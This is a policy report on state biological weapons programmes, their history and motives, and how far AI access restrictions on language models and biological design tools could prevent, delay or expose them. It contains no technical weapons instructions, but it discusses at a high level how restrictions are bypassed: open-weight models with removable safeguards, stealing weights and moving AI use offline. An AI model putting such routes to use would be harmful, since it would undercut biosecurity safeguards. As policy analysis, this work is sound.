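# State biological weapons programmes and restrictions on AI: what can be stopped, deterred and controlled

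## Biological weapons, AI systems and the question

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin, along with any means of delivering it, that its holder intends to use against people, animals or plants. A toxin is a poison that comes from a living thing, or a synthetic equivalent. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) counts about two dozen countries that have run organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century. Almost all of them kept their programmes secret. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and holding such weapons. It has 189 member states, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*).

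Artificial intelligence has renewed debate about biological weapons because some AI systems can now answer specialist questions in biology and others can design proteins. Developers have begun to restrict some users' access to certain capabilities for fear that someone will use them to develop a weapon. Experts disagree over whether these restrictions could stop a government that is determined to acquire biological weapons. If they could not, prevention would depend on deterrence and arms control, which are both harder for biological weapons than for nuclear or chemical ones.

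### What the term covers

According to UNODA's *Biological weapons*, a biological weapon generally has two parts, an agent and a delivery mechanism. Past programmes built delivery systems ranging from missiles to small assassination devices. A government may also want to use biological weapons off the battlefield, to kill an exile, ruin a rival's harvest or infect its livestock.

The BWC bans both parts but does not list forbidden organisms. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the treaty does not define the prohibited items, and the authoritative definition of a biological agent comes from a 1970 World Health Organization report. Purpose separates a weapon from a medical sample, so a culture of bacteria that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory is unlawful in a weapons laboratory. Toxins fall under both the BWC and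 the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*.

### How biological weapons differ from nuclear and chemical ones

Analysts can count nuclear and chemical weapons, at least roughly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimated that the world held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles. The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons that governments had declared. No such figures exist for biological weapons. Cross and Carus explain that countries have rarely stockpiled them, and that the large programmes relied instead on plants that could produce an agent and fill munitions when ordered to. An inspector who counted weapons before that order would therefore have missed most of the capability.

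Biological programmes are also hard to see. According to course material from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (EUNPDC), nuclear programmes leave distinctive signatures detectable from far away, and chemical programmes need industrial plants and large stocks. A biological programme has few features that are both peculiar to weapons work and visible from outside. Cross and Carus observe that many reports mention that Taiwan had, or may have had, a biological programme in the 1970s and 1980s, but none gives details, while much is public about its equally secret nuclear programme. Biological programmes are hard to see partly because most employed fewer than 100 people. The Soviet programme, with tens of thousands of staff over more than six decades, was an anomaly, and a military effort on that scale does leave traces such as dedicated units, exercises and written doctrine.

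Poor visibility produces false alarms as well as missed programmes. Carus studied the 44 countries that had come under suspicion of having a biological weapons programme since 1915. He judged that 23 had or probably had one at some point, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one (cited in Paxton and Yassif, 2024, in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit).

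Equipment and skills make matters worse because nearly all of them are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and hostile uses. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) recalls that early arms-control efforts even considered restricting breweries. The political scientist Tristan Volpe, a contributor to Paxton and Yassif's collection, identifies two difficulties. Biotechnology is used throughout the civilian economy, so intrusive inspections affect many innocent firms. Its military uses also look much like its civilian ones, so inspectors may learn little. He calls technologies with both properties a "dead zone" for verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreement. Cross and Carus contrast this with nuclear technology, which they describe as unambiguously weapons-related. That slightly overstates the difference, since enrichment plants also make reactor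 fuel, but a warhead or a nuclear test has no civilian equivalent. UNODA warns that even after a biological attack, investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate outbreak from an accidental or natural one.

### Two kinds of AI system, and what restricting them means

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the usual division of the AI side of the problem into large language models and biological design tools. Large language models, such as ChatGPT, are general AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. Biological design tools, a term Sandbrink coined, are specialised models that learn from biological data such as protein or gene sequences and help to design new ones. He expected language models to spread existing knowledge to more people, and design tools to extend what skilled people could make, possibly beyond anything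 found in nature. Together, the two might give more people those greater capabilities. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative.

Three years on, the distinction between the two has become less clear. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that operate specialised biological tools for users, who can direct the tools in plain language. It also reports the first AI design of a whole viral genome, for a virus that infects bacteria and not people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that nobody has yet published an AI design of a new human pathogen and shown in the laboratory that it works.

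An AI access restriction is any measure that keeps an AI capability from some users. A company can train its model to refuse certain requests, vet people who ask for more access, or decline to release the model. It can also guard the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft. Governments can control the chips that run such models. Bengio and colleagues report that several large developers added safeguards to new language models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Those developers had novices in mind, which matters when the user is a ministry with its own laboratories.

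Design tools are much more open. Google DeepMind limits its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers, but many others are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters, run the model and remove any safeguards. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools. A closer look at 57 leading tools, described by Chan and colleagues, found that 61.5 per cent of the potentially dangerous ones, about eight of thirteen, were fully open source. That is a small sample, but one good tool may be enough for a would-be user.

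The effect of a restriction depends on uplift, which is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than with the other means it has. Uplift depends on those other means as much as on the system. In a typical uplift study, researchers give one group access to a model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they perform a harmless substitute for the real task. Studies so far have found more uplift in desk work than in laboratory work, which still relies heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and from colleagues.

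Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level, but add that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialists, private data and advanced facilities. For example, a tool might save a beginner a year and a state laboratory only a month, yet only the laboratory may be able to use the saved time to produce a weapon. Public evidence on this point is thin. Published trials mostly recruit novices, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of the data on how state actors use AI is classified.

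### Two opposed claims

One view is that a state with laboratories, experts and money will pursue biological agents whatever AI firms do. Paxton and Yassif make a similar argument about controls in general. Because many states can spend heavily, and peaceful and hostile bioscience overlap so much, they doubt that controls on materials or knowledge can reliably keep states from the capability, and they would rather focus on changing what states want. Their argument concerns broader controls than AI restrictions, but it applies to language models because these supply knowledge. The state programmes of the twentieth century, which had no such models, also support their case. Lewis of CEPA, by contrast, argues that AI may make a sophisticated weapon easier to design but does not reduce the unpredictability that makes such weapons hard to use and unattractive to own.

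The opposing claim starts with actors who lack laboratories, experts and money. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that AI tools can cut the expertise, time and cost of designing or manufacturing a biological weapon. If AI supplies part of what an actor lacks, withholding it keeps a barrier in place. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane similarly argue, in Paxton and Yassif's collection, that limits on resources and expertise can thwart non-state actors, but that states are a harder problem. Sandbrink argues that AI could help states too. He points out that the difficulty of running large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and that AI that let a few people do the work of many would ease that constraint. He also suggests that design tools could make biological weapons more predictable and easier to target, and so more tempting to governments that have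 so far seen little use in them.

Much of both claims can be true, because they mostly concern different actors. They conflict over poorer states, which have a government's resources but few specialists, and over whether better tools would change a government's mind about having the weapons. Cross and Carus say they would not, because usefulness has driven past decisions far more than technology, and the number of programmes has fallen from a peak of ten in the late 1970s even as biology advanced rapidly. The historical record supports them, but most of the weapons in it did not work well, and Sandbrink's argument concerns weapons that might work better.

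Bengio and colleagues describe an unsettled dispute over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or mainly enables novices. If experts gain most, established programmes lose the most from restrictions, but they are also best placed to get round them. If novices gain most, the case for restrictions is strong and has little to do with powerful states.

### Three classes of actor

States with an established programme already have facilities, trained staff and an organisation that can keep a secret. States with little capacity have territory, a budget and diplomatic cover, but not the specialists or institutions. Lone individuals and small groups, including terrorist organisations, generally lack all of these and must also hide from the police.

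This report distinguishes actors by capacity. Headcount would be a poor measure because most state programmes employed so few people. Chan and colleagues divide actors more finely, also separating organised groups from lone actors and adding insiders, who have legitimate access and can evade vetting and monitoring. An insider may work alone or for a government, so this category overlaps with the other three.

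### Four things a restriction could do

People who say that an AI restriction works or fails often don't define what working means. The most demanding standard is prevention, in which the programme never produces a weapon because it needed the AI capability and couldn't get it. Earlier programmes didn't need AI, so preventing an established state from producing a weapon this way is plausible only if nobody could make that weapon by older methods. Prevention is much easier to imagine for a small group.

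A restriction may also delay a programme. Cross and Carus describe a government's intent as fluid, liable to shift with a new leadership, a changed threat, diplomatic pressure or public exposure. If a programme takes five years longer, the government may no longer want it by the time it is complete. But the delay lasts only until an equivalent model becomes available elsewhere.

A programme without the best tools might still produce a weapon, but a less reliable or less harmful one. That difference matters, because most past programmes never had effective weapons. For an experienced state, this would be the main effect of restrictions on design tools.

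Finally, a restriction may expose a programme by forcing it to do something others can notice, such as applying for access under a false name, buying chips through a front company or stealing a model's weights. Outsiders can observe so little of a biological weapons programme that such evidence could be more useful than the delay. But a restriction can also make a programme harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues point out, in writing about cyberattacks, that capable open-weight models let attackers move their AI use offline, where no one can monitor it. A weapons programme that a company had refused access could do the same.

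### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to punish it. A government weighs what it hopes to gain against the expected penalty, which is roughly the severity of the response multiplied by the chance that it comes. That chance depends on attribution, which means establishing who made or used a weapon with enough confidence to act, and on the will to respond. If either is missing, even a severe threat deters little. Gregory Lewis, another contributor to Paxton and Yassif's collection, compares the effect to that of ordinary policing, where a higher chance of being caught deters some people from crime. Amanda Moodie Muldowney adds in the same volume that even when the culprit is known, a proportionate response is hard to determine and the victim may be reluctant to admit what happened.

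Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. A government that expects early detection, vaccines and treatment to blunt an attack has less reason to prepare one. Denial requires defences that work and an adversary who believes in them, but it does not require identifying the attacker. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in the Paxton and Yassif collection that neither condition holds today. In her view, biodefence is generally weak, and a country that boasts of readiness it does not have may encourage the programmes it fears. She would instead try to convince governments that the drawbacks of developing these weapons outweigh the benefits. AI restrictions that kept development slow and expensive could help to convince them, but only if they doubted they could get round the restrictions.

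## Why states start, keep and abandon biological weapons programmes

Dissuading governments from pursuing biological weapons requires knowing why some wanted them. Most programmes on record were small and short-lived, with crude delivery systems. Cross and Carus count about two dozen, seven of which ran between the two world wars. As far as anyone knows, only the United States and the Soviet Union learned to spread agents on a large scale, and only Japan carried out large-scale attacks, in China during the Second World War.

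Programmes also ended for different reasons. By the end of the 1960s every Western programme had closed, and France, Britain and the United States relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence instead. Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to changes of regime, but defeat in war and United Nations inspections better explain the end of Iraq's. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had abandoned its programme by 1996, when Saddam Hussein still ruled.

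### The American renunciation

The American programme began in the Second World War, when the Allies wanted to be able to retaliate if Germany used biological weapons. Intelligence about German work was poor and overstated what Germany had. In Cross and Carus's account, this intelligence served more to justify the American programme than to drive it, because leading scientific advisers already saw biological weapons as a potential new form of warfare. The programme continued for more than two decades after the war.

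On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced lethal biological agents and weapons and limited further research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. No treaty required this, since the BWC did not yet exist, and he did not make the decision conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, the United States destroyed its offensive agents between 1971 and 1973.

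Nixon called the consequences of biological weapons unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. The United States also had strategic reasons to give them up. It already had a nuclear deterrent, and advisers such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that a cheap weapon of mass killing would help poorer countries more than it helped America, so America would be better off if nobody had one. The use of chemical agents in Vietnam and a nerve-agent accident that killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968 had also made chemical and biological weapons unpopular. Nixon's decision counts against the view that states which can build such weapons tend to want them, because he closed the most advanced Western programme after it had solved many of its technical problems.

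### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972, became a party in 1975 and expanded its programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had urged the leadership to use the new science of genetic engineering for weapons. The government set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian biotechnology organisation, whose institutes worked for the military alongside the defence ministry's laboratories. Biopreparat kept its cover for years because the treaty provided for no inspectors and the equipment had plausible civilian uses.

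American officials suspected a violation, and the State Department first formally reported one in January 1984, five years after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that Moscow blamed on tainted meat. But officials had little idea of the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. London and Washington pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and won visits to several sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme. Cross and Carus recall that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the failure to detect the programme the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

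President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Arms Control Association dates his admission to January and the State Department to 11 April, which is probably the date of his decree ordering the work to stop.

Soviet leaders' intentions for the weapons are still unclear. Milton Leitenberg and colleagues, in a 2012 history that Cross and Carus cite, found very little written doctrine, so the Soviet military may never have had a plan for using them in battle. Fear of the United States played some part. Nixon had given up American biological weapons without giving Moscow a way to check, and Alibek later wrote that he thought the renunciation was a fraud until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991.

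The United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union expanded its programme, although both had access to much the same science and both joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither the technology nor the treaty can explain why they chose differently.

### What Washington alleges now, and what the accused reply

The main public source on current programmes is the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024. It reports a "violation" by Russia and North Korea, meaning that the United States has determined that each broke its obligations. Iran and China are listed under "compliance concern", which means that the United States has reason to suspect a breach, but facts or law remain uncertain.

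The department assesses that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and still maintains an offensive one. Some of the department's evidence is classified. The published evidence includes costly renovation of a military virology institute at Sergiyev Posad, a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme, and annual declarations to other BWC members that leave out the military sites. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, also mentions a new maximum-containment laboratory at a Russian military virology facility. All this is suspicious, but none of it shows that Russia has a biological weapon, and a country could want such a laboratory for defence.

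The American wording on Russia has also hardened. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department had no evidence in 2010 that Russia's dual-use research was inconsistent with the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2017 it complained mainly that Russia had not documented what became of the Soviet material. By 2021 it asserted that Russia maintained an offensive programme, according to a bill in the U.S. Congress. New intelligence or a new reading of old intelligence could account for the change.

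Russia says it supports the treaty and accuses the United States of running military-biological laboratories in Ukraine. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* quotes the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complaining that neither country has answered Moscow's questions. Ukraine denies the charge. The United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about any treaty violation there, and that November the Security Council rejected a Russian resolution calling for an investigation. The accusation resurfaced in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, published material on 120 American-funded laboratories abroad, 40 of them in Ukraine. The Pandora Report objects that her evidence was four slides, none from a finished intelligence assessment and two taken from a Russian disinformation briefing.

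The US State Department judges that North Korea has a dedicated national biological weapons programme and has had some capability since at least the 1960s. Other assessments are more cautious. According to Lokmat Times, the US Defense Intelligence Agency considers that North Korea "probably" has a biological programme and "almost certainly" has a chemical one. South Korea's defence ministry wrote in 2022 that the North could probably produce agents on its own, which is a claim about ability. North Korea has sent BWC members only one declaration, in 1990, stating that it had nothing to report.

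The finding on Iran is weaker still. The department believes that Iran has not given up its intention to research agents for offensive purposes, and that it could turn legitimate research to weapons if its leaders asked. It does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open, which matters because it defines a state programme as an effort that the leadership has approved. Iran has publicly renounced biological weapons. In its annual threat assessment in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) repeated the finding about Iran's intention for the period before Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against the country.

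China is under suspicion for military research on toxins and for an offensive programme that the United States thinks it ran from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and never demonstrably dismantled. China says it complies with the treaty and never had an active programme. The State Department also says China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools for work with weapons applications. The Washington Times (2025) reported on this basis that China's military is using AI in such research, but the department's statement is only about what China could do with tools that are already public, which no company can now withhold.

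Past American accusations are a reason for caution. In 2003 the State Department alleged that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort; by 2010 it had no information that Cuba's work broke the treaty. Libya faced allegations for two decades, but inspectors who visited after it promised in 2003 to disarm found no evidence for them. Western intelligence also missed most of both the Japanese and Soviet programmes, so the four current findings could be wrong in either direction. Those on Russia and North Korea are the best supported.

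### Usefulness and the taboo

Cross and Carus think that governments' decisions have depended most on how useful the weapons are. Biological weapons act slowly and unpredictably, and the few countries that used them gained little. On this account, states signed the BWC readily because they gave up little by banning weapons that barely worked, and they earned diplomatic credit.

The political scientist Michelle Bentley gives more weight to a taboo, a shared sense that such weapons are unacceptable however useful they are. Almost every government that had a programme hid it, which is good evidence that the taboo has some force. Cross and Carus accept this and list opprobrium as one of the two main reasons why states have not acquired these weapons, but they deny that it is the chief one. If it were, they argue, the number of programmes should have risen as the norm came under strain, and it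 has not.

That argument depends on counting programmes that are kept secret. Chemical weapons allow a better test, because they also carry a taboo but have clearer battlefield uses. The US Intelligence Community says Russian forces have used chemicals in thousands of attacks in Ukraine since 2022, but expects Moscow to keep to the norm against large-scale use. In that case the taboo limited the scale of use without preventing it. If the same is true of biological weapons, the taboo would offer much less protection once someone built one that worked.

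### Advocates and rivals

Many programmes began with a persuasive scientist. Cross and Carus name Frederick Banting in Canada, Paul Fildes in Britain, Shiro Ishii in Japan, Robert Symington in Rhodesia and Wouter Basson in South Africa, among others. These men saw that biological agents could in theory become weapons, but had only vague ideas of how an army would use them. Some programmes already had staff and a budget when the search for a military purpose began. Leaders did not always direct the work. In Nazi Germany, the SS pursued offensive research against Hitler's explicit orders.

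Bureaucratic advocacy explains how a weapon of doubtful value can get funding, and why a programme might continue after the original reason for it has gone. It explains less well why most countries with capable biologists never started one. The advocates needed a government that felt threatened, or at least one that was willing to listen.

The most familiar explanation for biological weapons programmes is fear of a rival, and the Allied programmes of the Second World War are the best example. In other cases it is hard to tell whether that fear was the motive or a pretext. Poland's programme in the 1930s may have been a response to a suspected Soviet one, or preparation for sabotage under a future occupation. Cross and Carus conclude that reaction to an enemy can seldom be shown to have been the main cause.

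The US Intelligence Community gives fear more weight. It judges that adversary states probably keep offensive chemical and biological programmes partly because they believe that America and its allies have such capabilities. The judgement covers both kinds of weapon together, so it may be based more on one than the other. But it fits Alibek's account of Soviet beliefs. It also suggests that Moscow's false stories about American laboratories may do harm at home as well as abroad, because officials who believe them have a reason to keep a programme going.

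### Covert uses

Since 1945, intelligence and security services have run most programmes, mainly to kill individuals quietly, including dissidents, defectors, journalists and insurgents. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrilla groups, and the public learned of it only years later. Cross and Carus also consider it plausible that states would attack crops, livestock and infrastructure to weaken an opponent short of open war.

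Some of the usual drawbacks of biological weapons do not apply to targeted killings and similar operations. A security service does not need to cover a large area, and it may prefer a slow effect that a doctor could mistake for illness. Known assassinations have used toxins, which do not spread from person to person. According to the Pandora Report, five European governments hold that the toxin epibatidine killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison in 2024. The US Intelligence Community thinks that most states with chemical or biological programmes developed the weapons for targeted killings, special operations and similar tasks.

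However, the public assessment also says that some states have in recent years pursued, maintained or expanded large-scale capabilities for the battlefield. Cross and Carus see little future for such use. The assessment names neither the states nor the type of weapon, so it cannot show whether they are right.

### The "poor man's nuclear bomb"

Cross and Carus cite research by Poor Toulabi (2023) on the spread of nuclear and biological weapons, which does not support the common idea that biological weapons are the poor man's nuclear bomb. According to this idea, countries that cannot build nuclear weapons, or have not finished building them, will turn to biological ones as a substitute.

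Deterrence explains much of the difference. To deter an enemy, a government must reveal what weapons it has, but only the United States and Egypt ever disclosed a biological capability while they had one. Nuclear weapons also bring prestige, whereas a state exposed as having biological weapons is disgraced.

The Soviet Union had an enormous nuclear arsenal and the largest biological programme in history. North Korea, according to the United States, has both kinds of weapon today. These governments evidently thought that biological weapons could do something nuclear weapons could not, such as kill in secret or cause mass casualties without destroying buildings. France, Britain and the United States substituted one for the other in a weaker sense, in that having nuclear weapons made biological ones seem unnecessary. A poor country could still seek biological weapons, but these cases show that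 poverty and nuclear ambition are bad predictors of which states will.

### Does better technology create intent?

Some analysts expect advances in biology and AI to set off an arms race. Cross and Carus cite David Malet as an example. In his account, new methods could make biological weapons easier to build or more effective, and some governments would take an interest. Their rivals would see laboratories that could serve peaceful or military purposes, assume they were for weapons, and start programmes of their own. Theorists of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one country's effort to protect itself makes others feel less safe, and their response leaves everyone worse off.

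Cross and Carus reply that this is technological determinism, the belief that a technology drives its own adoption regardless of the politics, economics and institutions around it. They point to the fall in the number of programmes since the late 1970s. They also argue that past arms races, such as the Anglo-German race to build battleships before 1914, involved weapons that each side could see and count. A state cannot count a rival's biological capability, so it cannot tell when it has matched it. Russia has accused the United States of secret biological weapons work for a decade, but as far as anyone knows, this has not provoked another country to build such weapons.

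The falling count is their strongest evidence, but the Cold War ended and several regimes fell in the same decades, and small programmes may have escaped notice. The point about counting could also support the opposite conclusion, since a government that cannot measure a threat may overestimate it. The Russian campaign is a poor test of the security dilemma because most governments did not believe the accusations, and a rival's real breakthrough might frighten them more.

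The Soviet expansion is the hardest case for Cross and Carus, because a new technology helped to create a larger programme, with a well-placed scientist promoting it to receptive leaders. This is still consistent with their theory. They accept that capabilities, even potential ones, can shape intent, and they hold that usefulness matters most, so a technology that made biological weapons more useful would also make them more attractive. The disagreement is over whether AI or anything else will make them more useful.

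Cross and Carus consider the effect of AI on the threat untested and unproven, and doubt that it would overcome the organisational difficulties that have hampered past programmes. Sandbrink's argument that design tools could make weapons more predictable directly challenges this view, because unpredictability is much of what has put governments off. If he is right, restricting those tools would both slow programmes down and help preserve a reason for governments not to want one. Restrictions would do little to reduce the motive for covert killing, because that motive already exists and the old methods work.

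A government might also start a programme because it overestimates what AI can do. Earlier advocates of biological weapons won support with vague promises, and a scientist today could make a similar case by pointing to what AI has done elsewhere in biology. Such a programme might never produce an effective weapon, but it could still frighten a neighbour.

The arms-race view would gain support if existing programmes moved from security services to armed forces, or if a country without a programme began one soon after a technical advance or a rival's breakthrough, especially if its internal papers showed that this was the reason. The arguments of Cross and Carus would look stronger if several technically advanced and badly threatened countries went on declining to build such weapons as AI improved, or if records showed that leaders had rejected a proposal because they saw no use for the result.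 Outsiders might notice a programme moving to the armed forces, but they mostly depend on archives and defectors to learn a government's reasons. The first defector to describe the Soviet programme in detail came 14 years after the Soviet Union joined the ban.

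## What limits a state programme, and what AI could change

A government that wants biological weapons still has to build an organisation that can make them, and most programmes on record got poor results. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) take this as evidence that the work is hard, since more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if it were simple. The small programmes may be weak evidence, because some were meant to produce only enough poison for a few murders. But the two largest, the American and the Soviet, also struggled. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed people who had worked in them, compares them in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) with the programmes of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

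### Five kinds of work

A programme has to research, test and produce a weapon, fit it into an army or a security service, and conceal all of this. Written knowledge matters most in research, where scientists work out what might be possible. Testing depends more on time and facilities. Living organisms change and respond to handling in ways nobody can fully predict, so staff have to learn by trial and error. Lentzos and colleagues think the skills acquired this way are a greater barrier than the materials. Production needs teams that can repeat a result reliably, often in a different building from the research.

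Military integration does not depend on scientific knowledge or laboratory skill. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) recall in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, that after almost three decades the United States could research, produce and test biological weapons but had none that suited its military doctrine. The armed forces may never have had a clear use for them, in which case better science would not have helped.

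Each kind of work needs different people, and a failure in one can waste the work done in the others. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) stress that a weapons programme has to master every stage. States have a large advantage here. Cross and Carus cite James Revill and John Borrie, who argue that a militarily useful programme needs funding, contracts, facilities and long experience, which few groups can assemble without government support.

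### Tacit knowledge and teams

The Soviet programme provides the best evidence that instructions are not enough. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon, and Moscow ordered a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to produce it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the plant's staff received extensive protocols but could not make the weapon until the scientists who had designed it came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. The whole transfer took five years. The Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site. The receiving staff were professionals with state funding and the full written record, so they did not fail for lack of information.

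Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes between tacit knowledge held by individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have skills, some so habitual that they could not describe them. A team has knowledge that no single member fully possesses, and it tends to lose this when its members separate. An organisation has working habits that help its staff to learn from each other or prevent them from doing so. A state that hires one experienced weapons scientist therefore gets only part of what his old team could do. A state that reopens a programme after 20 years may also find the old files much less useful than it hoped.

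Open science has the same difficulty. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, gives the example of a controversial influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. The study drew on a large team's skills, which its eight-page article in *Science* could not convey.

According to Angeli Patel's write-up of a 2013 lecture, Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, argued that intelligence analysts concentrate on codified knowledge, meaning what people have written down, and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it. One of the cases in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* is the mobile weapons laboratories that American officials wrongly said Iraq had before the 2003 invasion. Her point also applies to AI, because an analyst who judges a model by the text it produces is considering only codified knowledge.

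### What secrecy costs

Tacit knowledge spreads through contact between people, which a secret programme has to limit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, concludes that clandestine programmes therefore suffer more than open ones. In the Soviet programme, secrecy raised the cost of the work and lowered its quality. Lynn Eden, who introduces the reviews, adds that secrecy, rigid planning, shortages and political interference led Soviet staff to care more about following procedure than getting results, and sometimes to fake the results.

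Secrecy also affects whom a government hires. Iraq began with reasonably good scientists, but the regime soon replaced many of them with loyal members of the Ba'ath Party. South Africa also chose people more for loyalty than for relevant skill. A leader who fears leaks has good reason to hire this way, but doing so weakens the programme.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, another of the reviewers, agrees with the book that the barriers are high, but thinks it is vague about what they prevent because it never defines success. The leak behind the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city, yet the book dates large-scale tests of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. The programme was therefore already capable of mass killing while it was still failing by military standards. Hymans also points out that South Africa's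 programme, which the book counts as a failure, did its main job of supplying death squads with assassination weapons.

Hymans also asks how a programme as badly run as the Soviet one achieved anything. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits the country's long history of research in the relevant sciences. Hymans suggests that the programme was so large and fragmented that its scientists could escape some of Moscow's interference, while Iraq's scientists could not escape Saddam Hussein's. Either explanation implies that a state with enough scientists and money can overcome these barriers, though slowly and wastefully.

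### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had more money and talent than any other terrorist group known to have sought biological weapons. Peter Bergen, writing for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in 2026, says the cult had tens of thousands of followers, received hundreds of millions of dollars in donations and recruited some of Japan's best young scientists. Its biological programme failed. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 used sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed 13 people.

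Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failure of Aum's biological programme mainly to its organisation. Aum ran the programme much as the Soviet Union ran its own, with secrecy, fear and a preference for loyal people, but it had neither the Soviet scientific base nor the protection of a state. It lost practical knowledge when security worries led it to move its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that Americans were calling biological weapons easy to make in order to trick terrorists into wasting their time. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation took an interest in such weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce. Exaggerated warnings about AI could also attract groups to biological weapons.

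Aum is weak evidence about states, because a government can give its scientists protected sites, legal cover and decades to learn, and does not have to move its laboratory to avoid the police. But the case does show that degrees and money are not enough to create a working team. An AI adviser might have corrected some of the group's scientific mistakes, but it would not have made Asahara choose his staff for competence.

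### Where AI could help a state that has experts

Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists on how AI might affect each stage of a weapons programme. Between 29 and 53 people answered each question on biology, and most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", with the largest gains going to those who already have expertise and resources. The survey records informed opinion rather than measured effects. Elsewhere in the study, Bajema and Zarka write that AI gives the most help to state programmes designing new agents and to mid-level actors, such as scientists who know biology but not weapons. A poorer state with a few good biologists would fall in the mid-level group.

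An established programme would most likely use AI as civilian laboratories already do, to search the scientific literature, propose designs, analyse results and help run automated equipment. A state can go further than a private user because it can afford to train its own models and may have classified data from earlier work that no company has seen. AI companies cannot refuse requests that a state sends to its own models.

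AI has less to offer in the later stages. Bajema and Zarka note that the work of turning an agent into a weapon has few civilian uses, so a model would have little data to learn from. AI and biology specialists also seldom work in the same institution, and bringing them together would be harder for a secret programme than for a company. Survey respondents thought automation could greatly help well-funded programmes scale up production, but the study adds that running automated equipment requires new practical skills.

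Automation might matter more for secrecy than for speed. If it reduced the number of staff, as Sandbrink suggested, there would be fewer potential defectors, and the remaining staff could share information more freely than a large workforce whose members have to be kept apart.

### The dispute over physical testing

Cross and Carus quote researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who wrote in 2025 that AI's usefulness depends on the stage of work, the actor and the actor's "absorptive capacity", or ability to use outside knowledge. The researchers accept that AI could help with design, but say that a team must still test designs repeatedly in the real world. They call the move to physical work "a significant pinch point". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argues that AI may help experts diagnose a failed experiment, but that they must then check the diagnosis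 in the laboratory.

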